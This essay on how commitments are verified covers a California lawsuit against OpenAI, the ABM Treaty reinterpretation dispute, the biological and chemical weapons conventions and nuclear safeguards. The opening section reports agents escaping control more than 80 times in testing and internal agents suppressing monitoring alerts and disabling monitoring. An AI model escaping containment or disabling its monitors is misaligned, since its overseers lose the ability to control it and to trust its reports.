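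Bonta may have had several reasons to leave SB 53 out. Its penalty is money, whereas he wants a judge to change how OpenAI works. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework could also become a dispute over the meaning of "Critical" or "in conjunction with". To show deception under the Unfair Competition Law, he needs to persuade a judge that the public was likely to be misled, which does not require settling what every threshold means. He could have cited an SB 53 violation as an "unlawful" practice under that law, but Vinyas's summary suggests that he used the nuisance claim for that purpose.

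Both laws are much older than SB 53, so Bonta could have used them against misleading safety claims in 2025. OpenAI's framework therefore carried some legal risk even when it was voluntary. But if OpenAI broke its framework and openly admitted it, a claim of deception under the older laws would be difficult, while the breach would still violate SB 53.

The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The SB 53 maximum is 400 times higher, but the total here depends on how the court counts violations. Twenty misleading statements, counted as one violation each, would cost the two defendants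 $100,000 together. If the court counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled customers, the total would be $500 million.

Court orders could matter more than the money, but Vinyas thinks the ones California requests are somewhat underspecified. Some other states that have sued OpenAI want it to disclose incidents, or to stop developing new models until third parties have verified its safeguards. According to a reply to Vinyas's post, the California case will probably move too slowly to have any effect unless the state seeks a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues.

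#### Eighty incidents and twenty-seven

OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed no more than a third of them. But the figures may not be comparable, since a company could reasonably publish serious escapes and leave out cases where an agent briefly reached a forbidden website. A list of all the incidents would show whether they are, but Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

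The investigation revealed a number that had not been public, but a subpoena gives the state less access than an inspector would have. According to Bonta, OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state can ask a judge to order fuller answers, but that takes time. The case may also give it access to internal documents.

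OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Bonta's account of the subpoenas contradicts the last point, and no court has yet decided who is right. There is more support for Pusateri's position on OpenAI's transparency compared with other companies. KQED reported in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment, though other developers' models may have escaped without being reported.

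In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, a disclosure Bonta cites in the complaint. The misalignment safeguards that OpenAI considered unnecessary for GPT-5.3-Codex in February are meant to deal with this kind of behaviour. The disclosure does not prove that the safeguards would have prevented it, or that OpenAI had a duty to adopt them for the earlier model.

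### The European Union's code

OpenAI also answers to a regulator in Europe. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter sets out in some detail what a framework must cover, which leaves a company less freedom than SB 53 does.

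The AI Act's legal duties apply to every company that offers such a model in Europe, whether or not it signs the code. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. A company that doesn't sign has to show this another way and can expect more questions from the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all three chapters in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Someone who read only the list of signatories could easily conclude, wrongly, that the Act's rules don't apply to Meta.

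For the first year, the Commission could not fine a company for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times the largest penalty for a single violation of SB 53. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

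## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: one text, two readings and a six-month exit

Most disputes over AI commitments are too recent for anyone to know how they will end, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty ran from 1972 to 2002, so its outcome is known. Partway through, the US government announced that the treaty permitted tests that the government had previously said were banned, although the text had not changed.

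In the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against each other's nuclear missiles. Each relied on being able to retaliate after an attack. If one side built a missile defense, the other would build more missiles to get through it, and in a crisis a partial defense might tempt its owner to strike first. The treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptor missiles apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

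### The two provisions in dispute

Article V, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, forbids both sides to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that are "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based". But the treaty allows both sides to develop and test fixed land-based systems at agreed ranges and to deploy a limited number. Article II defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

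The negotiators knew that lasers or particle beams might one day do the same job, and they dealt with this in Agreed Statement D, which accompanies the treaty. It begins with the duty not to deploy ABM systems except at the fixed sites that Article III permits. If someone creates systems "based on other physical principles", with components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars, the two governments are to discuss specific limits on them and agree to these by amending the treaty.

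The two provisions are hard to reconcile for a laser on a satellite. Article V bans even testing a space-based ABM system, but Agreed Statement D seems to leave limits on lasers to be decided later.

### The broad reading of 1985

In March 1983, President Reagan called for a defence that would make ballistic missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), included work on lasers in space. On 6 October 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on *Meet the Press* that the treaty authorised research, testing and development involving "new physical concepts". "Only deployment is foreclosed", he added, according to a note in the State Department's historical records.

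Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had prepared the argument in two and a half weeks:

1. Article II lists interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, so an "ABM system" means a system made of those components.
2. Article V bans space-based and other mobile "ABM systems or components". A laser is not on the list, so the ban does not cover it.
3. Agreed Statement D is therefore the only provision on lasers. It expects someone to create them, which requires development and testing, and it restricts only their deployment.
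4. If Article II already covered lasers, Article III would already forbid their deployment and Agreed Statement D would be redundant.

Sofaer added that Soviet negotiators had resisted limits on undefined future systems. If they had never accepted any, the United States would be obeying a ban that did not bind the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported the broad reading, called the text "at best ambiguous" and argued that it clearly treats advanced technologies differently from traditional ones. The second point is fair, since the negotiators would have had little reason to write a separate statement about future devices if those devices raised no separate question.

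### Nunn's case for the narrow reading

The Senate needed many months to get the negotiating records from a reluctant administration, according to Frye (1986, *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact*). In 1987, Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, then published a series of studies that rejected Sofaer's conclusions.

Defenders of the narrow reading pointed to the word "currently" in Article II, which suggests that the list describes the technology of 1972 and does not limit the definition. Agreed Statement D also calls future devices "ABM systems" with "components", the same terms that Article V uses. Because the statement begins with the rules for fixed sites, its mention of creating new systems makes sense for ground-based lasers, which both sides could develop and test. The statement is not redundant on this reading, because it makes explicit a ban that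 Article III only implies and distinguishes a laser that replaces an interceptor from a device that assists one.

These are good answers, but the drafting is clumsy enough that a lawyer could defend Sofaer's reading from the text alone. The negotiating record gives that reading much less support. In September 1971 an American delegate, Sidney Graybeal, asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, whether the draft of Article V covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. That December, another American, Raymond Garthoff, proposed the word "currently" because both sides recognised there could be future systems. The Soviet negotiators accepted it the next day and called it a significant concession.

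Sofaer suggested that Karpov might have meant only better versions of existing missiles and radars. Nothing in the notes supports this, but the notes are American and not an agreed transcript. Senator Arlen Specter complained in the New York Review of Books that the two sides' use of the secret record had "resolved nothing".

The public evidence is easier to check. During the 1972 ratification hearings, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said in a written answer about lasers that the treaty banned the development and testing of space-based ABM systems but allowed the development of lasers for fixed sites on land. Senator James Buckley voted against the treaty because it would prohibit testing a laser in space. Both governments then followed the narrow reading for 13 years. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, explained that reading in *Pravda* in June 1985, four months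 before McFarlane's interview.

The narrow reading is clearly better once this evidence counts. Sofaer withdrew his claim that the ratification hearings supported him. He also conceded in 1987 that both sides had believed Articles I, II and III together barred the deployment of devices based on other physical principles. The articles could do that only if the term "ABM systems" included lasers, and Article V uses the same term.

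In *Constitutional Bait and Switch*, a law review article opposing the broad reading, Koplow (1989) notes that Paul Nitze was the only former negotiator to endorse that reading and the only one with a post in the Reagan administration. The other negotiators also had a stake, since they were defending their own work, but their account matches what the government told the Senate in 1972.

### What the new reading permitted

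| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test an ABM laser at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Test an ABM laser in orbit | Banned | Allowed |
| Deploy an ABM laser in orbit | Banned | Banned unless both sides agree |
| Test a rocket interceptor in orbit | Banned | Banned |

The last row was inconvenient for the administration because the SDI weapons closest to deployment were rockets. Most lawyers regarded them as ordinary interceptor missiles, whatever sensors guided them. An internal memo that the State Department later published describes suggestions for an interpretation "broader than the broad interpretation". On this theory, if one component of a system used new physical principles, Article V would no longer restrict the others. A government could then test a banned rocket by pairing it with an exotic sensor. Nitze had accepted the broad reading but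 rejected this one.

The administration said it would keep its tests within the narrow reading for the time being as a matter of policy, but maintained that the law did not require it to. It had therefore loosened the legal limit it recognized before any test had exceeded the old one.

### Who could settle the meaning

Article XIII of the treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet representatives met in private to discuss compliance and ambiguous situations. They could exchange information voluntarily and propose amendments, but they could not outvote each other or issue a ruling. The treaty also gave no role to a court or arbitrator.

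The commission had some success when both governments wanted an answer. The United States once suspected the Soviet Union of building missile silos that a related agreement prohibited. The Soviets said they were command centres, and eventually laid out the parts where American satellites could see them. The commission had no comparable way to resolve a disagreement about what Article V meant.

The United States had already learned that it could not impose a definition on the Soviet Union. An interim agreement on offensive weapons, signed along with the ABM Treaty, restricted "heavy" missiles without defining them. American negotiators proposed a dividing line of 70 cubic metres. When the Soviet side declined, the United States issued its own definition. The Soviet Union then tested the SS-19, which counted as heavy under the American definition. As Koplow recounts, the United States had to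 acknowledge that this did not violate the agreement.

The Soviet Union could not impose its reading of the ABM Treaty on Reagan either, but it had some leverage. Until September 1989, it refused to conclude a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons unless the two sides settled how to interpret the ABM Treaty.

The Senate had its own reason to resist, because it had approved the treaty based on explanations like Laird's. Sofaer told senators in March 1987 that they had consented to "the treaty that was made, irrespective of the explanations" they had received. He later argued that a president could depart from such explanations unless the government had clearly intended them and the Senate had generally understood and relied on them. Nunn replied that senators would then have to write every important explanation into their approval, and "treaties so laden would sink under their own weight".

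Congress used its control over spending first. In a statement of 2 October 1987, held by the Reagan Library, Reagan objected that the Senate was legislating "unilateral U.S. adherence to the narrow interpretation". The final law was a compromise that mentioned neither reading. It allowed spending only on SDI tests on a published list, all of which complied with the narrow reading. Congress renewed similar limits in the following years, so a president who wanted to test a laser in space needed its consent as well as a favourable legal opinion.

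The Senate's second opportunity was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Nunn warned that he would not support it unless the administration backed down over the ABM Treaty, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*. In May 1988, senators voted 72 to 27 to attach a condition to their approval. It required the United States to interpret the INF Treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it when the Senate approved it, unless the Senate consented to a new agreement or Congress passed a law allowing a different interpretation.

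Reagan brought the INF Treaty into force on 1 June. Nine days later, he wrote to the Senate that he could not accept any reduction in the president's constitutional powers. Nunn answered that a president could not change the condition, or any other law, with a letter. The condition applied only to the INF Treaty, and the next administration continued to endorse the broad reading of the ABM Treaty.

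### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet Union committed a more conventional breach. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. The rule was meant to expose preparations for a nationwide defence early, because large inland radars could help guide interceptors and take years to build. In mid-1983, American intelligence discovered an early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory.

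The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Article XII relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and forbade each side to interfere with them or deliberately hide things from them. This worked well for a radar, which is hard to conceal. But the Soviet Union claimed that the radar would track objects in space, and the treaty did not limit where radars for that purpose could be built. American officials replied that the radar closely resembled other Soviet early-warning radars and filled a gap in their coverage.

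By March 1987 Reagan had reported the radar to Congress as a violation six times, according to a speech in the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (1987), and the Soviet Union still denied that it was one. Mikhail Gorbachev's government let an American congressional team visit that September and stopped construction a month later. It then offered to dismantle the equipment if the United States accepted the narrow reading of Article V. It dropped this condition in September 1989, and the next month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze called the radar "to put it bluntly, a violation of the ABM Treaty".

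The United States found the radar before it could operate, but the two governments took another six years to agree that it was a breach. In the deterrence formula, the chance of detection was close to one, but the chance of an accepted ruling depended on the violator. The Soviet Union probably admitted the breach more because Gorbachev wanted better relations than because of the treaty's procedures. Still, the satellites gave the United States a specific complaint to make during those years. They could not help settle the dispute over Article V, because both sides knew the facts and disagreed about what the text meant.

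### Leaving with six months' notice

Article XV made the treaty's duration unlimited but let either side withdraw with six months' notice if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised "its supreme interests". The notice had to describe those events. The other side could dispute the explanation, but the withdrawing state made the decision.

President George W. Bush gave Russia and three other former Soviet republics notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. He argued that the treaty blocked necessary tests of missile defences, as the Arms Control Association noted on the day of the announcement. *The ABM Treaty*, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, identified the ban on mobile and space-based systems as the provision his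 administration found restrictive. The broad reading would not have removed the problem, because Article V bans ordinary interceptor rockets on ships and aircraft under either reading.

Withdrawal ended the promise, but it gave Russia a date and a stated reason. The United States had announced its reinterpretation without notice on a Sunday talk show, and still expected the Soviet Union to obey the treaty. General Royal Allison, one of the American negotiators, had argued that a government wishing to abandon the limits should do so "frontally, not by skirting the issue". Even the Heritage Foundation's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*, which opposed the treaty, warned that ignoring the treaty's obligations would set a dangerous precedent for other arms control agreements.

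Article XV was stricter than most exit clauses because it required a state to give a reason for withdrawing, but the ABM Treaty still fits Helfer's argument that states promise more when they can leave. Two hostile governments accepted permanent limits on defending their own cities, and it is hard to imagine either doing so without a way out. The case does not test the argument, though, because nobody can observe what they would have signed without Article XV.

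In practice, the treaty also gave more than six months' warning. A nationwide defence takes years to develop and build, and Articles V and VI banned some of the early steps, so a government that obeyed them until it withdrew would still have had most of that work to do. Under the broad reading, however, it could have finished testing a space-based laser before giving its six months' notice.

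## The biological and chemical weapons bans: similar words, different inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 make almost the same promise, but only the chemical convention requires members to open weapons depots and chemical plants to international inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few weeks before the ABM Treaty, and was also breaking it during the radar dispute. The convention gave other governments no right to inspect Soviet laboratories, and the satellites that found the radar near Krasnoyarsk could not see inside them.

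### Two nearly identical promises

Article I of the biological convention, reproduced in *BTWC Text* (1972), commits each party "never in any circumstance to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins that have no peaceful justification. Article I of the chemical convention commits each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons. It also bans their use, whereas the biological convention leaves that to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which had already banned the use of both kinds of weapon.

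Both bans depend on what a substance is for. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and a waterworks may keep chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. Someone who found either substance would need to know how much there was and what it was for before calling it a breach.

| | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | None in the treaty | Weapons, weapons plants and relevant civilian plants |
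| Routine inspection | None | Yes |
| If a state suspects a breach | Consultation, then a complaint to the UN Security Council | Requests for clarification, then a challenge inspection |
| Standing organisation | None, only a support unit with four posts | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with about 500 staff |
| Notice before leaving | Three months | 90 days |

The biological and chemical weapons conventions have practically the same exit clause, which uses the ABM Treaty's language about extraordinary events and supreme interests. They differ mainly in who can establish a breach.

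Under the biological convention, a state that complains to the Security Council should submit "all possible evidence", which it has to gather from outside the accused country. Only the Council can then start an investigation, and any of its five permanent members, including the Soviet Union and later Russia, can veto it. No state used this procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal would have failed even without the vetoes, but the accused country was able to veto an investigation of itself.

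A single permanent member of the UN Security Council can block an investigation under the biological convention. Under the chemical convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours.

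Since 1987, parties to the biological convention have also promised each other yearly reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants. Nobody checks these reports, and many governments do not send them.

### Sverdlovsk and Biopreparat

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military microbiology compound. The authorities blamed contaminated meat from illegal market stalls and refused to let independent scientists investigate, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The United States asked what had happened in 1980 and got the same explanation. In 1992, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that there had been an accident at the compound.

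The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993, interviewed the victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound, and that livestock had died in villages farther along the same line, a pattern tainted meat would not have produced. The study relied largely on addresses, medical records and weather data, so a small outside team could probably have found the cause in 1979 if the Soviet Union had let one in.

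The compound was part of a programme that the Soviet Union expanded after it signed the ban. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine company that hid weapons work at some forty sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists profile *Biopreparat*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director who defected, as saying that the programme employed about 70,000 people, 40,000 of them at Biopreparat. One defector's estimate deserves some caution, but even a quarter of that number would have been a very large workforce to keep secret.

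Biopreparat was difficult to expose partly because it did the medical work it advertised. FAS reports that roughly half of its staff developed new weapons while the rest worked on cures and antidotes, so a visitor could have met scientists doing legitimate research. Western governments learned how large the programme was from a defector in 1989, not through the convention. When the United States and Britain confronted Moscow the next year, Alibek brought the draft reply to Viktor Karpov, the diplomat who had answered American questions about Article V of the ABM Treaty. Karpov reportedly told him that he knew none of the reply was true.

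Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive research in April 1992, and that September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites. The agreement broke down within a few years over access to Russia's military laboratories. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme, call the present situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". They think Russia may still have parts of an offensive programme but cannot tell, because three military laboratories remain closed to outsiders.

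Without routine inspections, it was also harder for a country that was complying with the convention to prove it. In the late 1960s, the United States had fed the Soviet Union false hints of a secret American biological programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have reinforced a mistaken Soviet belief that the United States had never given up these weapons.

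### What the chemical inspectors counted

The chemical convention's results are easier to measure. On 7 July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last munition in any member's declared stockpile. Since 1997, the organisation had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, so the two countries held almost all of the declared weapons.

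The OPCW stationed inspectors at destruction plants while the plants were running. By 2013, when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, it had carried out more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries. In a normal year it also visits about 240 of some 5,000 declared industrial sites. If it chose sites at random, each would have about a 5 per cent chance of a visit in any year and a 40 per cent chance of at least one in ten years. In practice, inspectors go more often to plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably use a site it had not declared.

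The Chemical Weapons Convention required countries to destroy their stockpiles by 2007, with extensions possible until 2012. The two largest owners both finished years late, Russia in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The delays were public knowledge at the time because inspectors kept count of the weapons destroyed.

### Syria, Salisbury and the unused inspection

Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus and under the threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. OPCW specialists then found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly without resolving them. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks in 2017 and 2018. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024,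 the OPCW estimated that more than a hundred additional sites might have been connected to his chemical weapons.

The inspectors had removed most of a large arsenal and shown that Syria's declaration was unreliable, but they had not stopped the attacks. The remedies were also weak. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's vote in the organisation, but a government accused of gassing its own citizens could easily tolerate that penalty. The convention's last resort for the gravest cases is referral to the UN, including the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia used it in 2017 to end a joint UN–OPCW investigation that had blamed Syria for a sarin attack.

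In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its chemical weapons, but the confirmation covered only the stockpile Russia had declared. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies responsibility. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury attack and the 2024 death of the opposition activist Alexei Navalny.

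A challenge inspection is meant for suspicions like these, but no government had requested one by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect. The accused state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the border before letting them onto a disputed site. That may be long enough to clean a laboratory that made a few grams of nerve agent, though not to move a thousand tonnes of it. If the inspectors then found nothing, the accused government could present the result as proof of its innocence, and the accuser might have revealed an intelligence source. The right to request an inspection may still deter some large violations, since a government can't be sure that nobody will ever use it, but there is no good way to measure this effect.

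### Why states comply, or seem to

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that governments usually intend to keep their treaties. Some breaches are deliberate, but most come from ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or changes that take longer than the negotiators expected, so it makes more sense to clarify the rules and help countries that fall behind than to threaten them. The late destruction of the American and Russian chemical stockpiles fits this well. Burning nerve agent safely was slow and expensive. The other members responded with extra reporting instead of sanctions, the United States helped pay for a Russian destruction plant, and both countries eventually finished.

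Biopreparat does not fit. The Soviet Union had no trouble understanding the ban, and it would have saved money by complying.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) gave a different explanation in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Compliance with a shallow treaty is high because it requires little change. States usually gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement. In the deterrence formula, depth raises the gain on the right-hand side, so something on the left must also rise.

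The biological convention required much less change from the United States than from the Soviet Union. President Nixon had renounced offensive biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before he signed the convention, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. The Soviet Union would have had to give up a programme it valued, and it faced almost no enforcement. The chemical convention did not require especially large changes from the United States either, because Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the old stockpile in 1985. American compliance with the two conventions is therefore weak evidence that either one changed American policy.

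Jana von Stein (2005) studied this problem statistically in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* Earlier work by Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions mostly kept to it. Von Stein suspected a selection effect, in which the countries that signed would have complied anyway. She used a model that allowed for unobserved reasons for signing, and found that the commitment itself did little to constrain countries. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by comparing signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what a signatory would have done if it had not signed.

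North Korea may be an example of screening. It joined the biological convention in 1987 but has never joined the chemical one, which would have required it to declare its weapons and admit inspectors. Egypt, Israel and South Sudan are also outside the chemical convention. North Korea may value chemical weapons more than biological ones, but joining a ban without inspectors would have carried little risk even if it planned to violate the ban. A treaty with inspection may therefore have a better record partly because it keeps some likely violators out.

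### How much of the difference comes from inspection

Biological and chemical weapons differ in ways that affect both how willing states are to give them up and how easily states can hide them. The OPCW therefore cannot be credited with the whole gap between 70,000 weapons workers under the biological ban and 72,000 tonnes of destroyed weapons under the chemical ban.

To use chemical weapons on a battlefield, an army would need a lot of them, along with bunkers, trucks and shells that inspectors can count. A biological programme can keep a few vials and grow what it needs later, in fermenters that could also make vaccines. Destroying a stockpile matters less if a government can replace it in weeks. Governments were probably more willing to agree to chemical inspection because it was likely to work.

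The military value of the two kinds of weapon is harder to compare. Gas became much less useful once armies began issuing masks and protective suits. Germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own soldiers, which should make them easy to give up, but the Soviet Union evidently thought they were worth having. The timing also differs, because governments signed the chemical convention after the Cold War, when Russia was short of money and had less use for an ageing arsenal.

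Russia is a somewhat better comparison because it belonged to both conventions. Between 1997 and 2017, it let inspectors watch it destroy about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons but kept its three military biological laboratories closed to outsiders. The government was roughly the same in both cases, though the weapons differed. The Salisbury attack suggests that Russia also kept some chemical capability. Inspection seems to have made it very difficult to keep a large arsenal, but still possible to keep a small secret supply.

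Iraq offers some evidence that inspectors can find biological weapons too. It accepted UN inspectors with far greater powers than the OPCW has, but only because it had lost the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents, and the following month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, that it had put them into weapons.

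### The protocol that failed in 2001

The parties to the biological convention tried to add inspections. In 1994 they set up an Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument, "including possible verification measures", according to a history by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023). The resulting draft protocol would have created an organisation whose inspectors would visit declared sites and investigate suspicious ones. By early 2001, governments still disagreed about how extensive the visits should be and about export controls, which poorer countries saw as a barrier to legitimate biotechnology and exporters saw as a safeguard.

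In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no further changes could save it. It argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped.

These two objections could both be true, though they may sound contradictory. A foreign inspector on a short visit might learn which strains a laboratory studies and which vaccines it is developing, but not whether someone emptied a fermenter the week before.

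The United States also had work it did not want inspectors to see. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how to defend against it. Officials called the project defensive and lawful. Article I allows agents for "protective" purposes, but its separate clause on weapons and delivery devices does not mention protection. That clause bans those "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and lawyers can disagree about whether a test copy fits that description. Under the convention, the United States decided for itself whether its project complied.

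*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control in general is that inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could exploit what it learns. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies both conditions. In an invented example, if inspectors needed ten visits a year to detect cheating reliably, but six visits revealed enough about an army's vaccines for an enemy to choose a germ that defeats them, no number of visits would work.

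With chemical stockpiles, the two conditions were fairly easy to meet, because counting old shells before incinerating them tells a rival little that it can use. Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases, was at the other extreme. Saddam feared that full openness would expose him to attack, and the United States did use the UN inspections to spy on his security services.

The trade-off also depends on how governments design the inspections. During a challenge inspection, the chemical convention lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment and limit which rooms inspectors enter, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in other ways. American chemical companies helped work out such procedures and supported the treaty, while American drug companies were much more hostile to the biological protocol. Better procedures might have exposed less sensitive information.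 It is less clear that inspectors could still have caught violators, because in biology the sensitive details are often the evidence they need.

### The negotiations in 2026

Verification then disappeared from the convention's formal agenda until 2022, when the parties created a new working group. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, described the group's talks as the first formal discussion of the subject in 20 years. The group again works by consensus, so any government can block the result.

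Even a successful outcome would not lead to inspections soon. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chairman proposed a second working group to develop verification measures, possibly including mandatory declarations and on-site checks. That group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless governments called a special conference earlier.

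CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, states that delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the text by the end of August 2026. The figure overstates how close they were, because agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned whether verification measures should be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on transfers of materials and technology among the most contested subjects, much as they were in 2001.

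The largest powers say they want verification but mean different things by it. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Two months later, China called for a legally binding protocol, as CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports. Guthrie asks whether governments would trust a shared system if they could not see how it reached its conclusions. Guthrie also asks whether the system might leak classified information used to train it, the same worry that helped defeat the 2001 protocol.

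The working group opened its last scheduled session in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

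## Nuclear safeguards: a standard agreement with confidential arrangements beneath it

Nuclear inspectors have rights that nobody has under the biological convention. Countries that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and each must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. Nearly all sign the same safeguards agreement, which follows a model called INFCIRC/153. Under the model, published as the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities within its territory", so that the agency can verify that none of it goes into weapons. Iran's agreement, in force since 1974, opens with almost exactly these words, and Saudi Arabia's follows the same model.

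How closely inspectors look at a country depends on up to three other documents:

| Document | Effect on inspection | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small quantities protocol | Suspends most of it | Yes |
| Subsidiary arrangements | Set the detailed procedures | Usually not |
| Additional Protocol | Gives inspectors more information and access | Yes |

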